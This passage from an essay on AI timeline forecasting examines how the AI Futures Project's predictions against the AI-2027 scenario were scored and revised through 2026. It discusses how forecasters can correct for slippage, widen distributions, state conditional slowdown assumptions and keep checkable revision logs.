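| July 2026 | The same, with newer data | About 75% | August 2027 |
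| August 2026 | A revised set of predictions | 70–90% | March to October 2027 |
| November 2026 | Only how much AI speeds up AI progress | Five months ahead | Not comparable |

The one-month delay is large for a record of only four months, although the autumn check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, treated it as a vindication of the scenario. If four months of the scenario take five, then at the same pace the 21 months to the start of the takeoff will take about 26, a delay of five months. A one-month error in such a short record shifts the forecast by about five months.

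Lifland and Kokotajlo had more data in February, but their result depended on how they combined it. Averaging over categories of prediction, the method they preferred, gave 58–66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. By the formula, the takeoff would start in April 2028 at 58% and in May 2027 at 84%.

The separate results varied even more:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was 74.5% in mid-2025. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85%, so AI made about a fifth of the expected gain.
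- OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's time horizons, at an 80% success rate, ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in the authors' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of a graph they had shared. The graph contained an error.

The increase from February to August was partly real and partly due to a change in what the team counted. In August they dropped the mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been slow, and that alone would have raised the average.

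November's result measures how much AI was speeding up progress at that moment, whereas the earlier percentages measure how far AI had come since April 2025, averaged over many predictions. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate of the speedup and found that the scenario reaches the same level five months later. AI could have advanced less than the scenario predicted and still be speeding up progress more than predicted. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI was about four months behind in mid-August 2026, which doesn't rule out a five-month lead in speedup by November.

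In February, the speedup from AI was among the measures behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. They had also allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A constant pace is a poor assumption when the forecast event is an acceleration, because the slow early months indicate little about how steep the later rise will be.

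Some of the evidence was also not public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The August comparison may therefore have been published after the acceleration began.

Forecasters can just as easily overcorrect in the new direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but worried that some people were moving them too far. He put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also noted that when growth is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can move the date dramatically. METR's own range, from 1.3 to 3, is wide enough to allow such a shift.

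### Should forecasters add years because earlier forecasts slipped?

The simplest correction is to add some years to the current AI forecast because past ones have slipped. To do this consistently, a forecaster has to extrapolate the slip. If the forecast date is *D* years away and slips by *r* years every year, the distance shrinks by 1 − *r* years each year and reaches zero after *D* / (1 − *r*) years. Between 1972 and 2012–13, survey dates slipped by 0.5 to 0.9 years per year. At those rates, a forecast of five years becomes 10 to 50 years.

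Extrapolating the slip can also make a correct forecast wrong. If a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, the correct median is year 20, and it slips by half a year for each year that passes without the milestone. Extrapolating that slip until the median meets the current date gives 20 / (1 − 0.5), or year 40, the last possible date. This extrapolation assumes that the milestone will keep failing to arrive, although there is an even chance that it arrives in the first 20 years.

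The result also depends on which part of the record the forecaster uses. Most revisions from 2020 to 2024 moved dates earlier, so a forecaster using the same reasoning in 2024 would have subtracted years.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh suggest testing such patterns by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still hold. They think Moore's law passes, because it is hard to find a plausible change that would have broken it while technological civilisation lasted. The rule that AI forecasts slip does worse, because many of the old forecasts would have looked much better if researchers had made deep learning work twenty years sooner.

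Lifland has used a more careful version of the correction. In April 2025, two variants of his team's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI slightly stronger than the automated coder of later forecasts. Lifland put his own median at 2030, because the model might be wrong or leave something out, and because other methods seemed to give later dates. In January 2026, according to AI Futures Project, he again put the automated coder later than the new model did, by about a year and a half. But he put AGI a year and a half earlier than the model, which ignored the chance that AI would speed up hardware design and the rest of the economy.

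In August 2026 Lifland wrote that he was glad he had made the first adjustment, since 2030 now seemed closer to the truth than the model's date of December 2028. He adjusted the new model's date for unknown problems too, but by less because the team had tested that model better, and forecast the automated coder for January 2030. In November he and his colleagues all expected a superhuman AI *researcher* in 2027. A company that could do without its human researchers could presumably do without its human programmers too, so his date for the coder must have moved more than two years earlier in three months.

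The episode shows how a correction for optimism can overshoot. In April 2025 the allowance covered the ways a model might be too optimistic. The largest surprise since then was an acceleration that the model had given a very low probability, and an allowance for delays could only make that error larger. The November forecast may also turn out to be wrong, and then Lifland's caution will look better again.

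Doubts about a model are often a better reason to widen a forecast than to shift its median. Suppose a model gives a median of four years, with a 10% chance of arrival within two years and a 90% chance within eight. The table uses a log-normal distribution to compare two ways of allowing for errors in the model.

| Forecast | Median | Chance within one year | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
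| The model | 4 years | 0.5% | 8 years |
| Two years added to every date | 6 years | 0% | 10 years |
| Twice the spread | 4 years | 10% | 16 years |

Adding two years to the forecast rules out an early arrival, which is a strong claim for a sceptic who doesn't trust the model. Widening the forecast's range instead makes both early and late arrivals more likely. Because delays have no upper limit, it also raises the average time to arrival from 4.6 years to 7.2, which gives the sceptic some of the delay they wanted.

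This agrees with the advice of Armstrong and colleagues that exposing a model's hidden assumptions should usually increase uncertainty, since the model doesn't cover futures in which those assumptions fail. Brendan Halstead, Lifland's co-author, made a similar adjustment in August. He lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. He changed only the later part of the forecast, however, so he too was allowing mostly for delay.

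### Keeping forecasts comparable

Many apparent revisions are changes of milestone. Forecasters can prevent these by writing down a test and keeping it. Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean by an AI timeline, from the date when a system first has some capability to the date when everyone is dead. A forecaster who finds a better milestone can give dates for both the old and the new one on the same day, which connects the two series. Lifland and colleagues partly did this in November, when they gave odds for both the superhuman researcher and the milestone that the team had been calling AGI. This lets readers see that the AGI forecast moved earlier as well.

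Publishing a whole distribution prevents the confusion of modes and medians that produced the headlines of January 2026. It also shows what forecasters disagree about. These are the team's August forecasts for an automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
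| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead gave the same odds of a very early arrival, but their medians are 14 months apart and their 90% dates are almost twenty years apart.

A distribution also lets forecasters separate the effect of time passing from the effect of new information. If January 2027 ends without an automated coder, Kokotajlo's August forecast loses its first 10%, and the new median is the date by which he had given a 55% chance. That date is at most four months after his original median of November 2027, provided that his monthly probabilities fall after the original median. Any longer delay would have to come from something other than the months that passed without an automated coder. Lifland's three dates aren't enough for a useful calculation, because his 50% and 90% points are forty years apart. The calculation would need his full curve,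 and the team publishes these curves on its website.

Forecasters should also state whether they are assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Members of the AI Futures Project had made different assumptions about this, so part of their disagreement may have been about politics. The assumption matters more now that a slowdown is a real possibility. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, while METR was still examining his company.

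Forecasters can easily combine a conditional forecast with a separate forecast of the condition. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. If a slowdown then becomes more likely, the overall chance falls but the 60% stays the same, so readers can tell that the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. The forecaster needs to define a slowdown in advance, or they could blame any missed date on one.

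### Keeping a record that others can check

A dated log of revisions protects against faulty memory, but only if the forecaster writes down the reasons at the time. When the AI Futures Project compiled its forecast history in January 2026, Lifland said he had forgotten some or all of his reasons for two of his 2024 revisions. The team's later records are better. For April 2026, it lists each reason separately, so someone can rerun the model with one change at a time to see how much each contributed.

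A log should also record the order of events. In August, the team tried to choose inputs without looking at the resulting dates, so that the three methods would be a fair check on each other. But Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the coding-speedup method before he set his own inputs for it. Because the team disclosed this, readers know to give a little less weight to the agreement between his results from different methods. Under a similar arrangement with Anthropic, METR could say whether its findings depended on the evidence that the company redacted.

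Regular updates also keep a record from overstating how often forecasters change their minds. Those who publish only when their views change leave out the months when they saw the news and kept the same forecast. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to publish an update every quarter. The next one came late, in mid-August, because the team had been busy with other publications, and another followed on 10 November because of METR's findings. The August update was useful partly because it showed that the team's dates had barely changed before the new evidence arrived.

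Sarma and colleagues recommend adding triggers, which are events that force a reassessment regardless of the schedule. Their examples are AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They think yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s. But forecasters who update more often may overreact to news. The volunteers in Augenblick and Rabin's study changed their probabilities more than their evidence justified. A forecaster can limit this by writing "no change" when the news is what they expected.

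### Getting an early warning

Using several methods protects against an error in any one of them, but much less if they share inputs. Suppose three methods each have a typical error of two years. Averaging them cuts the typical error to about 1.2 years if their errors are independent, but only to about 1.9 years if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because the AI Futures Project's three methods agreed, but within three months new evidence had made all three outdated. Each method extrapolated a trend from before most of the acceleration was visible.

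Sarma and colleagues therefore want independent institutions and people from other fields, such as econometricians and historians of technology, to test influential models. METR is close to being such an institution. According to Chan and Huamani, it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Its report changed the forecasts more than the team's own new methods had, probably because it included data that outsiders had never seen.

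Forecasts about the next few months let people find errors before the final date arrives. In his analysis for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave Anthropic credit for making a prediction about powerful AI, but wished it had been more precise and included intermediate steps. He had himself predicted that, on work that is cheap and easy to check, AI would manage tasks about four times as long as METR's figures suggest. He later wrote for Redwood Research that the real factor was around 20 and could be well over 100. Because he had published his prediction, he could see which assumption had failed and revise his forecast towards faster progress.

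However, Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests of AI often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so forecasters need to keep adding new indicators. Public indicators also lag behind what companies have built. Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI research done by AI the most important thing for companies to track.

When a model misses on a near-term indicator, forecasters should give it less weight. Kokotajlo's version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. If a rival model had given 20%, and the true speedup is 1.7-fold or more, the odds should shift towards the rival by a factor of at least five. If METR has overestimated the speedup and the true figure is 1.3, this argument for the rival no longer holds. Forecasters therefore need to check the measurement as carefully as the model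 before they change a forecast date.
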